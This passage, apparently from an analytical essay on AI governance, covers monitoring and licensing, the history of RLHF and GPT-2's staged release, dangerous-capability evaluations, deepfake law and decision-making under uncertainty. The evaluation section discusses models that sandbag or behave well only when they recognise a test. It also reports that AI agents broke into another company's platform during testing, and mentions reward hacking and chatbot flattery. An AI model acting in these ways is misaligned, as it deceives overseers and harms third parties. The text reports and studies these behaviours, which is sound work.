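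Monitoring for rare misuse also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100 million conversations are real attempts to make a weapon, and an automatic filter catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent conversation in a thousand. It will flag 99 real attempts and about 100,000 innocent conversations. If staff read everything the filter flags, they will read about a thousand innocent private conversations for each real attempt they find. Adding a second, stricter filter before staff read anything would reduce that number, as would limiting the search to a few extreme subjects. Deleting innocent conversations quickly would limit the damage from a leak or a police demand for records.

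Privacy can conflict with remedies for present harms in the same way. New York requires the operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, which they cannot do without analysing what users write. Sharma and colleagues could study Claude's effect on its users' judgement only by examining their conversations. Whether monitoring is justified therefore depends on how serious and how likely the harm is, how much the company has to read to prevent it, and who else can obtain the record. It depends little on whether the harm is present or future.

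Licensing would require a developer to obtain permission before it trains or releases a model. A licensing body could use the same procedure to refuse a biased hospital program and a dangerous frontier model, so licensing would address both present harms and future risks. Unlike liability, it would apply before any damage occurred, and it would not depend on a company's promises about itself. New York and Illinois have adopted something similar to a licence. From January 2027, no large developer may operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the administrative costs. But the acts don't require a developer to pass a safety test before filing. The developers they cover have at least $500 million in revenue, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

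A real licensing requirement would favour the companies that already dominate the market. If an application cost $10 million to prepare, it would take 2 per cent of the annual revenue of a company with $500 million and all the revenue of one with $10 million. Large companies would also supply most of the experts who advise on the standards, and could press for standards that their own products already meet. A licence could therefore slow the race to release but concentrate power further, while breaking up the largest company would do the reverse.

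The case for licensing is nonetheless good where one release could kill many people, because no fine afterwards would be adequate. It is weaker for ordinary software, where an injured person can sue and a regulator can order changes. A revenue exemption like the one in the three state acts would spare small companies the cost, but it would also exempt a small company that had built a dangerous model. A licence based on what a model can do would avoid that gap, if the state paid for small applicants' tests and the licensing body had testers who did not work for the largest applicants.

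## Where has anticipating future AI improved present practice?

Several remedies now in law or company policy, such as dangerous-capability evaluations, began as preparations for AI systems that nobody had yet built. If such preparations have also improved how people build and govern current systems, someone who cares only about present harms has a reason to support them.

### What a success would have to show

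Success stories are easy to assemble afterwards. People have predicted so many things about AI that some of the predictions were bound to come true, and a vague warning can fit almost any later event. A convincing case has to meet three conditions:

- somebody described the problem at a known date, before it was common, and in enough detail that the description could have been wrong;
- a path leads from that description to something that developers, companies or governments did, through shared staff, a citation or a clause in a draft law;
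- the practice brought a benefit that would probably not have come otherwise.

The third condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can rerun history without the warning. Often the practice would probably have arrived anyway, but later. A warning that brings a safeguard forward by two years deserves credit for two years of its benefits, minus any damage the practice did.

### Learning from human preferences

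In 2017, reinforcement learning usually required someone to write a formula for the program's reward, which nobody could do for many tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Any simple formula for success would be a proxy open to reward hacking. They traced recent concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems to this difficulty, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among other works. They wrote that a way to tell a system what people actually want would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

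Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. A program tries out some behaviour, and a person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The first program then trains to collect as much predicted reward as it can, while people go on judging its newest attempts. If A and B are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is

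P = e<sup>A</sup> / (e<sup>A</sup> + e<sup>B</sup>).

Equal totals give each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

The method developed by Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1 per cent of what the program did. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip by hand, but a simulated robot learned to do one from about an hour of feedback. Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting new judgements throughout training kept the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, which was an early remedy for reward hacking on a very small scale.

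This work led to chatbots in a few steps. Researchers applied the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to summarising text and then to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then to rank several answers to the same request. They used the rankings to train the reward model, and then trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both this paper and the original work. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT, and its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) states that the original motive was progress on long-term alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), with no commercial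 purpose.

| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Contractors' choice between answers from the largest models | They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 also received worked examples |
| Invented information in tasks such as summarising | 21% of answers, against 41% for GPT-3 |
| Toxic text after a request to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text without such a request | About the same |
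| Toxic text after a request to be toxic | Much more |
| Two tests of social bias | No significant improvement |

The comparison is still informative, though both models are long out of date, because they shared an architecture and differed only in this extra training. Contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion adjustable weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

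The gains were largest where the user and the company wanted the same thing. A model that follows instructions better is also better at writing abuse when a user asks for it. The technique also failed to reduce bias, one of the main concerns of AI ethics. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that it fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to human values in general. Training on approval also tends to produce flattery, as it later did in a version of GPT-4o.

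Some of the benefit would have come without the reward model. A version of GPT-3 that only imitated the contractors' examples gave better answers than the original. It also produced the least toxic text of all the models compared, although Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many of its answers in that test were very short or broken. The approach also predates 2017, when Christiano and colleagues credited earlier researchers with the basic idea and claimed only to have made it work on much harder tasks. Still, the safety motive gave people worried about advanced AI a reason to try training systems on expensive human judgements, which Christiano recalls most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought impractical.

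Some members of the AI safety community think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did harm because it made chatbots good enough to sell. Christiano defended his work in an online essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One critic in the comments claimed that human feedback was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational product that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public did not know how good language models had become. He thought that imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

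Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic was counting all spending on AI, which might be $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and on that basis Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Neither had a way to measure how much later general AI would have arrived if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

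The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as further evidence. Microsoft apparently released it without this kind of training, and it was much less viable as a product. That account of Bing's training was a guess. If it is right, the technique spared ChatGPT's users the threats and insults that Bing's users received, and preventing that behavior also removed an obstacle to selling chatbots.

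Christiano also argues that other people would soon have developed the technique. If he is right, the blame for hastening a race and the credit for better chatbots should be reduced equally. Preference learning clearly meets the first two conditions. On the third, a useful improvement and the products that depended on it probably arrived somewhat earlier than they otherwise would have.

### The 2018 misuse report and GPT-2

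In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a forecast of how people could deliberately use AI to do harm. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and to make some new ones possible. Their examples included fraudulent emails tailored to each victim, attacks with swarms of small drones, and propaganda aimed at individual voters.

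Brundage and colleagues also asked whether researchers should go on publishing everything they discovered. They suggested further research on three options: assessing the risks of a result before publishing it, sharing certain results only among trusted organisations (for instance, to help them find weaknesses in software), and "central access", in which customers use a model on its owner's computers without receiving a copy. They also warned that companies should not use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

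One of them was Jack Clark of OpenAI, and within a year his company had to make such a decision. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company released a much smaller model and withheld the full one because it feared malicious use, mainly the mass production of disinformation.

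The decision was unpopular among researchers who worked on language. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, many of them said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press attention. The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was correct, but thought OpenAI had handled the release badly and had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

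In May 2019 the company replaced its refusal with a staged release, publishing versions with 8 per cent, then about a quarter, then about half of the full model's size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, says the purpose was to allow time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey, adds that the company hoped to give society time to adapt.

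Outside researchers used the time to study GPT-2. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the second version, 6.72 for the third and 6.91 for the full model, and OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI also built a program that detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but judged the program too inaccurate to use alone. In November 2019, nine months after the announcement, OpenAI published the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

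That result has at least three explanations. The staged release may have discouraged misuse, the danger may have been small from the start, or people may have misused the model where OpenAI could not see it. The first explanation is the weakest, because several teams had already copied GPT-2 by August, and anyone with their skills and equipment could have done the same. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, who made one of the copies, said that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of a similar model, applauded the intention but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare.

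The staged release therefore meets the first two conditions, but nobody has shown that it prevented any misuse. The case that it set a precedent is stronger. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended that independent auditors examine proprietary models during staged releases. It also suggested that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering reports without fear of losing access.

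Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, first offering the model on hosted computers. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the leak removed most of the benefit of staging the release.

OpenAI itself moved to central access in June 2020, when it began letting developers use GPT-3 over the internet without giving them the weights. Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report, later worked at the company and helped write its account of what followed. OpenAI found and stopped hundreds of people or groups that were trying to misuse GPT-3, which would have been impossible if they had been running their own copies. But OpenAI might well have chosen central access without any warning about misuse.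 A company that wants to charge for a model has a reason to keep it on its own computers, and the 2018 report had described central access as an already emerging business practice.

The misuse also differed from the forecasts. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but it also had to deal with spam promoting dubious medical products and with users who role-played racist fantasies. The company had limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. A trial then showed that the limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts could be the greater danger. The preparation still had some value, because monitoring set up for propaganda gave the company a way to discover the spam.

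### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use. It had no special rules for models with no single intended use, such as one that could draft a school essay, a computer program or a legal letter. Before most people had used one of these general-purpose systems, groups including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, pressed lawmakers to cover them.

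In May 2022 the French presidency of the Council of the European Union proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI systems, and the Council kept a version of them in the position it agreed on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been public for only six days by then, so it could not have prompted a clause that national governments had been negotiating for months.

ChatGPT did change the later negotiations. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own, more detailed duties for the models underlying products like it. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The political agreement of December 2023 kept binding rules and added the category of systemic risk.

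Lawmakers would almost certainly have discussed general-purpose models in 2023 even if nobody had raised them earlier, but they would have started late in the negotiations and without a Council position that already accepted some duties. With three large governments opposed, binding rules might have failed. The third condition is therefore fairly well supported, but only if the benefit is the existence of the law. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so it is too early to credit the duties with a measurable reduction in harm.

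### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The 2018 report also recommended that AI developers use red teaming extensively, a practice from computer security, and that researchers try to predict how advances in AI would help hackers. Dangerous-capability evaluations combine the two ideas. In 2023, researchers from several leading laboratories proposed using such tests to inform decisions about training and release. That November, the British government founded an institute to carry them out, now called the AI Security Institute.

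A successful attack in a test shows that a model can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failed attack shows much less, because the model might have succeeded with different tools or instructions. In one test of whether models could exploit a buffer overflow, a common programming flaw, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5 per cent of the time. Other researchers then ran the same model with better supporting software, and it succeeded 71 per cent of the time on the first attempt and every time when allowed several. A company that had based its safeguards on the first test would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with the model.

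To judge the risk of misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at getting a model to perform. The company that developed the model can help by giving them a version without safety training or letting them train it for the dangerous task. Evaluators lose this advantage if the company publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state with specialised staff and a large budget.

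The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 belong to this more tractable kind because they concerned what people could do with the model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it to look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. This resembles the 2018 proposal that trusted organisations share offensive research to find vulnerabilities.

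The number of flaws defenders find is a poor measure of whether such a restriction works. Suppose they find 1,000 flaws and repair 700 before a comparable model becomes widely available. If attackers would have exploited 50 of those 700, the head start prevented attacks on only those 50. Attackers can still exploit the 300 unrepaired flaws if they find them. Repairs also protect only the users who install them, and the head start lasts only until another developer catches up, as happened in 2019 when others made copies of GPT-2.

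Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about tests for loss of control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long regarded uncontrolled AI as the main danger. A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly on it. Developers could try to train models not to do this, but only on tasks for which people have examples of good performance. One kind of test puts a model in a situation where it seems able to do harm unobserved. Bad behaviour would prove that something is wrong, but a model might behave well only because it had recognised the test.

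Companies often assume in their safety policies that weaker abilities will appear before dangerous ones, giving them a warning and enough time to react. Suppose a company tests its model every time the computation used in training doubles. It has at least one chance to stop if the warning ability appears after one doubling and the dangerous one after three, but no chance if both appear between two consecutive tests. Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to expect the warning ability to appear first, since a single improvement could produce both at once.

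A test after training can also come too late, because a model could do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Testing can itself cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such an evaluation, and any estimate of what these tests have achieved has to include that harm.

Even so, the case for the third condition is reasonable. A company that sells a writing assistant has little commercial reason to find out whether the same model can break into a network, and even less to let a government institute check. Without people who took future misuse seriously, officials would probably know much less about what current models can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can help inform policy and prepare society, but deny that passing one can guarantee safety.

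### Sexual deepfakes

Some early warnings change very little. Deepfakes are images or recordings in which software imitates a real person. In late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing their report, users of the discussion site Reddit began posting large numbers of pornographic deepfakes, which put other people's faces on the performers. The report describes these videos in a chapter on political security and treats them as an early sign that people would no longer be able to believe what they see.

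The forecast was good about the technology but missed the main harm. Many of the videos were labelled as fictitious, so viewers were not deceived, but the people whose faces appeared in them had not consented. The report described countermeasures such as software that detects forgeries and methods for proving that a picture is authentic. These help a voter check whether a politician really gave a speech, but they don't help a schoolgirl whose classmates are sharing a nude picture of her that they all know is fake.

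Websites responded first. After heavy press coverage, Reddit and several others, including pornographic sites, began to restrict deepfake videos and discussion of how to make them. Brundage and colleagues thought this had probably slowed the spread somewhat, at least among less skilled users. Legislators were slower, except in a few American states that passed laws from 2019. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, required disclosure that a deepfake was artificial, which again protected the viewer more than the person shown.

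The United States passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025 after victims, including teenage girls, campaigned for it. The act makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but gave them a year to set up a removal procedure.

In early 2026, before that year had ended, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. A removal procedure deals with one picture at a time, usually after other people have seen it, while Grok could produce another in seconds. A tester with a few photographs could have discovered the problem before the feature was released. In the months that followed, the EU amended the AI Act to ban AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse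 material from 2 December 2026.

The 2018 warning has a clear date, but it was partly about the wrong harm, and the abuse it described had already begun. The case fails the second condition. Neither the Take It Down Act nor the EU ban can be clearly traced to the report, and the victims and the publicity their cases received are a more obvious source of both. Many places already punished sharing real intimate photographs without consent, and lawmakers could have extended that offence to fabricated ones earlier without forecasting how good the technology would become.

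## Under what conditions does forward-looking work help governance now?

Researchers who warned about deepfakes in 2018, when the technology was new, misjudged whom it would hurt most. By the time victims had shown lawmakers the main harm, a chatbot could produce deepfake images in seconds. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects on society. Later they know the effects, but changing the technology is slow and expensive because so much of the economy depends on it.

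The car was one of his examples. In 1908 manufacturers could have changed its design without much trouble, but nobody could have predicted how badly exhaust fumes would pollute cities. By the time people found out, millions of drivers and several large industries depended on the existing design.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma ruled out useful foresight. Taken literally, it does, because people don't know what to change early on and can't change it later. Collingridge advised keeping a technology controllable, so that people could still correct it once they learned what it did. He did not think better prediction would resolve the dilemma. OpenAI kept the option of correction when it ran GPT-3 on its own computers, while a company that publishes a model's weights gives it up. Liebert and Schmidt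 warn that Collingridge's criteria, applied strictly, could mean that nobody develops new technologies at all.

### Which risks people have controlled in time

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Controlling a risk takes knowledge of how it arises and enough legal, technical and political power to act on it. Parson found that the two often conflict, as Collingridge had said, but that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table lists his six kinds of case. The AI examples in the last column are not Parson's, and some fit only loosely.

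| Kind of risk | Parson's example | Why control was easier or harder | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Pollutants from new products and factories | Easier: regulators already knew what the pollutant did | Bias in a hiring program |
| Rare disasters in a few well-run facilities | Civil aviation, nuclear power | Easier: operators could build in several layers of protection | Theft of a frontier model's weights |
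| Dangerous research | Early experiments in combining DNA | Easier: funders could pause the work | Experiments with models that may escape a test environment |
| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Damage to the ozone layer from refrigerants | Harder: scientists disagreed, and an industry already existed | Distorted beliefs after long chatbot conversations |
| Harm that depends on how people react | Smartphones and adolescent social life | Harder: the effects appeared only after wide use | Gradual loss of human influence |
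| A vaguely defined technology | Nanotechnology, AI | Harder: one name covered many different activities | "AI" as the subject of a single law |

Aviation and nuclear power show how far control can make up for missing knowledge. Nobody can calculate every way a reactor might fail. But reactors are few, their operators are mostly competent, and almost everyone agrees that a disaster must not happen, so engineers can add safeguards without knowing which one they will need. Parson notes that even the Chernobyl accident, with about 4,000 projected cancer deaths, will kill fewer people than pollution from American coal-fired power stations did in 2010 alone. He adds that a few decades with few deaths cannot prove that a rare catastrophe is under control.

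The DNA experiments of the early 1970s are harder to interpret. Researchers paused them, assessed the danger, tightened their laboratory rules and resumed, and no catastrophe followed. Parson accepts that the safe outcome may have been due to good management or luck. Companies pay for most frontier AI research, so public funders have less power to arrange such a pause.

The most useful lesson for AI, in the first row of the table, is that a new system can do harm in an old way, and preparing for that takes little foresight. Someone who had never heard of neural networks could have predicted that a program trained on past hiring decisions would repeat them. An uncontrollable machine would do harm in a way nobody has yet observed, and the severity of that harm would depend partly on how much authority people had given the machine. The question of whether governments should regulate "AI" before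 they understand it therefore has no single answer, because the word covers risks from both ends of Parson's range.

### When an "if" becomes a "then"

Scholars who studied nanotechnology in the 2000s tried to turn early control into a regular practice, which they called anticipatory governance. Guston (2014), in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, defines it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three parts are foresight, which means exploring several plausible futures; engagement, which means involving members of the public; and integration, which means having social scientists and humanities scholars work alongside engineers, who can then adjust their research while they are doing it. Guston concedes that anticipatory governance may not completely solve the problems of governing technology.

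Consulting people whom a technology already affects can correct a forecast. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) might have identified the main harm of deepfakes if it had consulted women who already appeared in them.

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to much of the ethical writing about nanotechnology. He says a typical argument begins with "if this technology arrives" and ends with "then we must act now", and by then has dropped the doubt about whether it will arrive. For example, if medicine could abolish ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. That is a legitimate question about an imagined world, but Nordmann complains that some people turn it into the claim that anyone who questions research on immortality today is complicit in murder.

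Nordmann also considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on implausible futures. While ethicists debated machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' moods, and Nordmann thought the implants deserved the attention more. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, shares this worry about applied ethics but accepts that far-fetched examples can help test a general moral theory.

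Other ethicists replied that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without guidance until it was too late to use it. A grave enough outcome can justify preparation even if it is unlikely, and an issue is not more important just because it is current. On this view, people should focus on whatever is most valuable, and how speculative a question is is only one factor in judging that. Remoteness alone is indeed a poor reason to ignore a problem, but the reply does not answer Nordmann's complaint about arguments that gradually turn an improbable event into a certain one.

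A forecast can be right about a technology and still be a bad guide to the law it needs. Nordmann criticised the argument that if machines acquired ever greater agency, criminal law would have to hold them responsible. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform, so the condition has partly been met. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a court can hold a company responsible without putting a program on trial.

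Nordmann accepts some extrapolation, such as climate projections, which follow from conditions that people have already created. He also thinks critics can properly examine visions of the future that researchers use to justify currently funded work. Many predictions about more capable AI fall into this second category, since companies are spending heavily to make them come true.

An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School sensibly suggests that, for other forward-looking work, the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the less their work can support practical recommendations. For example, an ethicist can usefully ask what people would owe a conscious machine but cannot write a product standard for one.

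In *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, Urueña (2022) answers Nordmann by separating four ways of using the future. People can try to predict it, plan for a future they want, explore several possible futures, or examine the assumptions behind futures that others describe. Urueña agrees that prediction can lead to the problems Nordmann identifies, including an illusion of control. He defends examining assumptions as a remedy for these problems, because people who do this ask who finds a future plausible or desirable, and why.

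A recent set of AI scenarios shows how hard it is to keep these uses apart. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote them for policymakers and describes them as "not predictive". Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether major powers sign a safety agreement, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded the combinations they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types.

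Some of the combinations CFG discarded matter. It left out the combination of openly available powerful models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy. That is a reasonable way to prepare for trouble, but an official who read the scenarios as forecasts would conclude that publishing powerful models always ends in disaster. CFG also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, although governments have sometimes raced because they misjudged what a rival could do.

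### How likely does a harm have to be?

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, starts from the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accuses the journal *Nature* of forgetting this in a 2023 editorial that dismissed warnings of extinction from AI as fearmongering. He argues that *Nature* should have taken the warnings seriously even if it didn't believe them, because it could not be nearly certain they were wrong.

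His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the supplier had predicted such a failure six months earlier. The night before the launch, they spent hours arguing for a delay, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100.

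Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough standard for AI. He treats this rate as an upper limit on acceptable risk because far more is at stake than one aircraft. By this standard, even an expert would have to be extraordinarily sure of being right to set aside the danger of extinction.

The principle is a sound rule for deciding what to study, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, a minor delay compared with the loss of seven lives, but many proposed AI measures cost a great deal and might not work. Many other conceivable disasters would also meet a threshold of 1 in 10 million, and no government can prepare for all of them.

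A simple model adds what is missing. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that acting now costs c and brings a present benefit b. A future harm of size L has probability p, and acting early would prevent an extra share d of it. Acting now is better than waiting if

b − c + p × L × d > 0.

Let c be 10, L be 1,000 and d be 0.2, so that early action would prevent a fifth of the harm. If the measure has a present benefit of 6, its expected future benefit must exceed the remaining 4, so p must exceed 2 per cent. If it has no present benefit, p must exceed 5 per cent. If the present benefit is 10 or more, any probability above zero is enough.

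Two people who disagree completely about the future of AI can therefore support the same measure if its present benefits cover its costs. A register of AI incidents might be one such measure. The more the case for a measure depends on preventing disasters that may never happen, the more its supporters have to agree on a forecast. Supporters also have an incentive to exaggerate b, so someone else should estimate it.

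The model leaves out the cost of a late response. A government that waits may later have to pay for emergency measures, such as replacing insecure software throughout a country. If those measures would cost another 200 and early action would make them unnecessary, the required probability falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent when b is 6. The model also leaves out what people might learn by waiting, which favours delay if warning signs are likely to appear before the harm becomes severe.

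Often nobody knows p. If experts' estimates run from 0.5 to 10 per cent and b is 6, the result runs from a loss of 3 to a gain of 16, so the model cannot show whether the measure is worthwhile. Price answers that officials regularly have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but when the range includes both a loss and a gain, a government should look for a cheaper measure, or one with more present benefit, before it seeks a more confident estimate.

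Very small probabilities cause a different problem. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing the wallet over. The model has the same weakness. If p is one in a million and d is 0.2, a claimed harm of a billion units still contributes 200, and anyone can raise that figure by claiming a larger harm.

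Price accepts the objection in principle. He would rely on the expertise of the people raising an alarm, and he adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The value of d offers a further defence, because people who invent a remote threat rarely have evidence that their remedy would prevent any of it. If d is zero, the size of the harm makes no difference.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

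The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts for an international group of governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve so fast that officials have to weigh a risk before scientists have much evidence about it. Acting early may lead to measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared and make some kinds of protection impossible.

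*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against demanding too much proof before regulating AI. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies long used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. The evidence on AI is also uneven, because developers control access to their systems and therefore much of what outsiders can study. The paper proposes that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and it lists 15 goals that would help. Governments could learn from mandatory incident reports, for example, whether or not the worst predictions are right. Such reporting duties still have costs, but they reduce uncertainty about p and bring some present benefit.

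In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) urge governments to prepare further ahead. They argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, but do not estimate either harm. Their most useful proposal is for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities. Strict requirements would apply soon if progress were fast, and would relax if it slowed. Until governments pass such laws, they say, companies should make "if-then" commitments, stating which safeguards they will adopt if tests find a particular dangerous ability.

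The name of these commitments resembles Nordmann's "if and then", but they avoid the error he described because they take effect only if somebody finds the ability.

Continuing the illustration shows the value of testing first. Suppose a measure costs 10 and has no present benefit. A model has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring a dangerous ability, and if it does, there is a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 1,000, so p is 2 per cent. Adopting the measure at once would prevent only 4 in expected damage, for a net loss of 6. Suppose instead that the government runs a test costing 1 and adopts the measure only if the test finds the ability. The expected cost falls to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, while the expected damage prevented is still 4, for a net gain of 1. That gain disappears if the test misses the ability half the time.

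This assumes that the measure works just as well when the government adopts it late, and that somebody will keep the promise. CFG considered a future in which a leading company crosses one of its own danger thresholds without the safeguards it had promised, and was very unsure whether the company would stop or find a way to continue. Bengio and colleagues want independent scrutiny of the commitments, and want regulators to base rules for everyone on the best of them.

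They also suggest a way to cope with unreliable tests. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. The burden would be lighter for weak systems, because their safety is easier to show. The requirement should therefore seem easy to meet to people who expect little from AI and necessary to those who expect a great deal. A regulator could still demand more paperwork than a weak system needs, which is why Bengio and colleagues want light rules for small, predictable models.

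Parson had recommended something similar for technologies in general. Governments that impose controls early should be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn more. He would delegate more of these decisions to technical bodies, and he admits that this moves power away from elected ones. A legislature could keep some of that power by setting the aims and an expiry date itself.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to policies that make sense only if one forecast is right. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. If they are right, restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies to prevent a superintelligence from escaping would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences. They also think that estimates of the probability of extinction are too poorly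 grounded to guide policy.

Their alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to absorb whatever damage AI causes. Finding and repairing software flaws, for example, protects hospitals from today's criminals and would also help against a more capable attacker later. In the model, such measures have a large b, so the value of p matters less.

The argument for resilience is strongest for harms from which people can recover. Bengio and colleagues also want such defences, but expect that sufficiently capable systems would eventually get around them. If they are right, resilience would fail in the case that worries safety researchers most. The argument also depends on a forecast that change will be slow enough for institutions to adapt. Someone unsure of that forecast has reason to support both resilience now and triggered restrictions for a few irreversible harms.

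### How accurate the forecasts have been

AI forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later co-wrote the proposal for automatic triggers, advised people to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists long after those five years. A medical school that had followed his advice would have done present harm by acting on a forecast.

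More systematic studies have found the opposite error, forecasts that underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, about the future of AI. It checked the near-term forecasts in 2025. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

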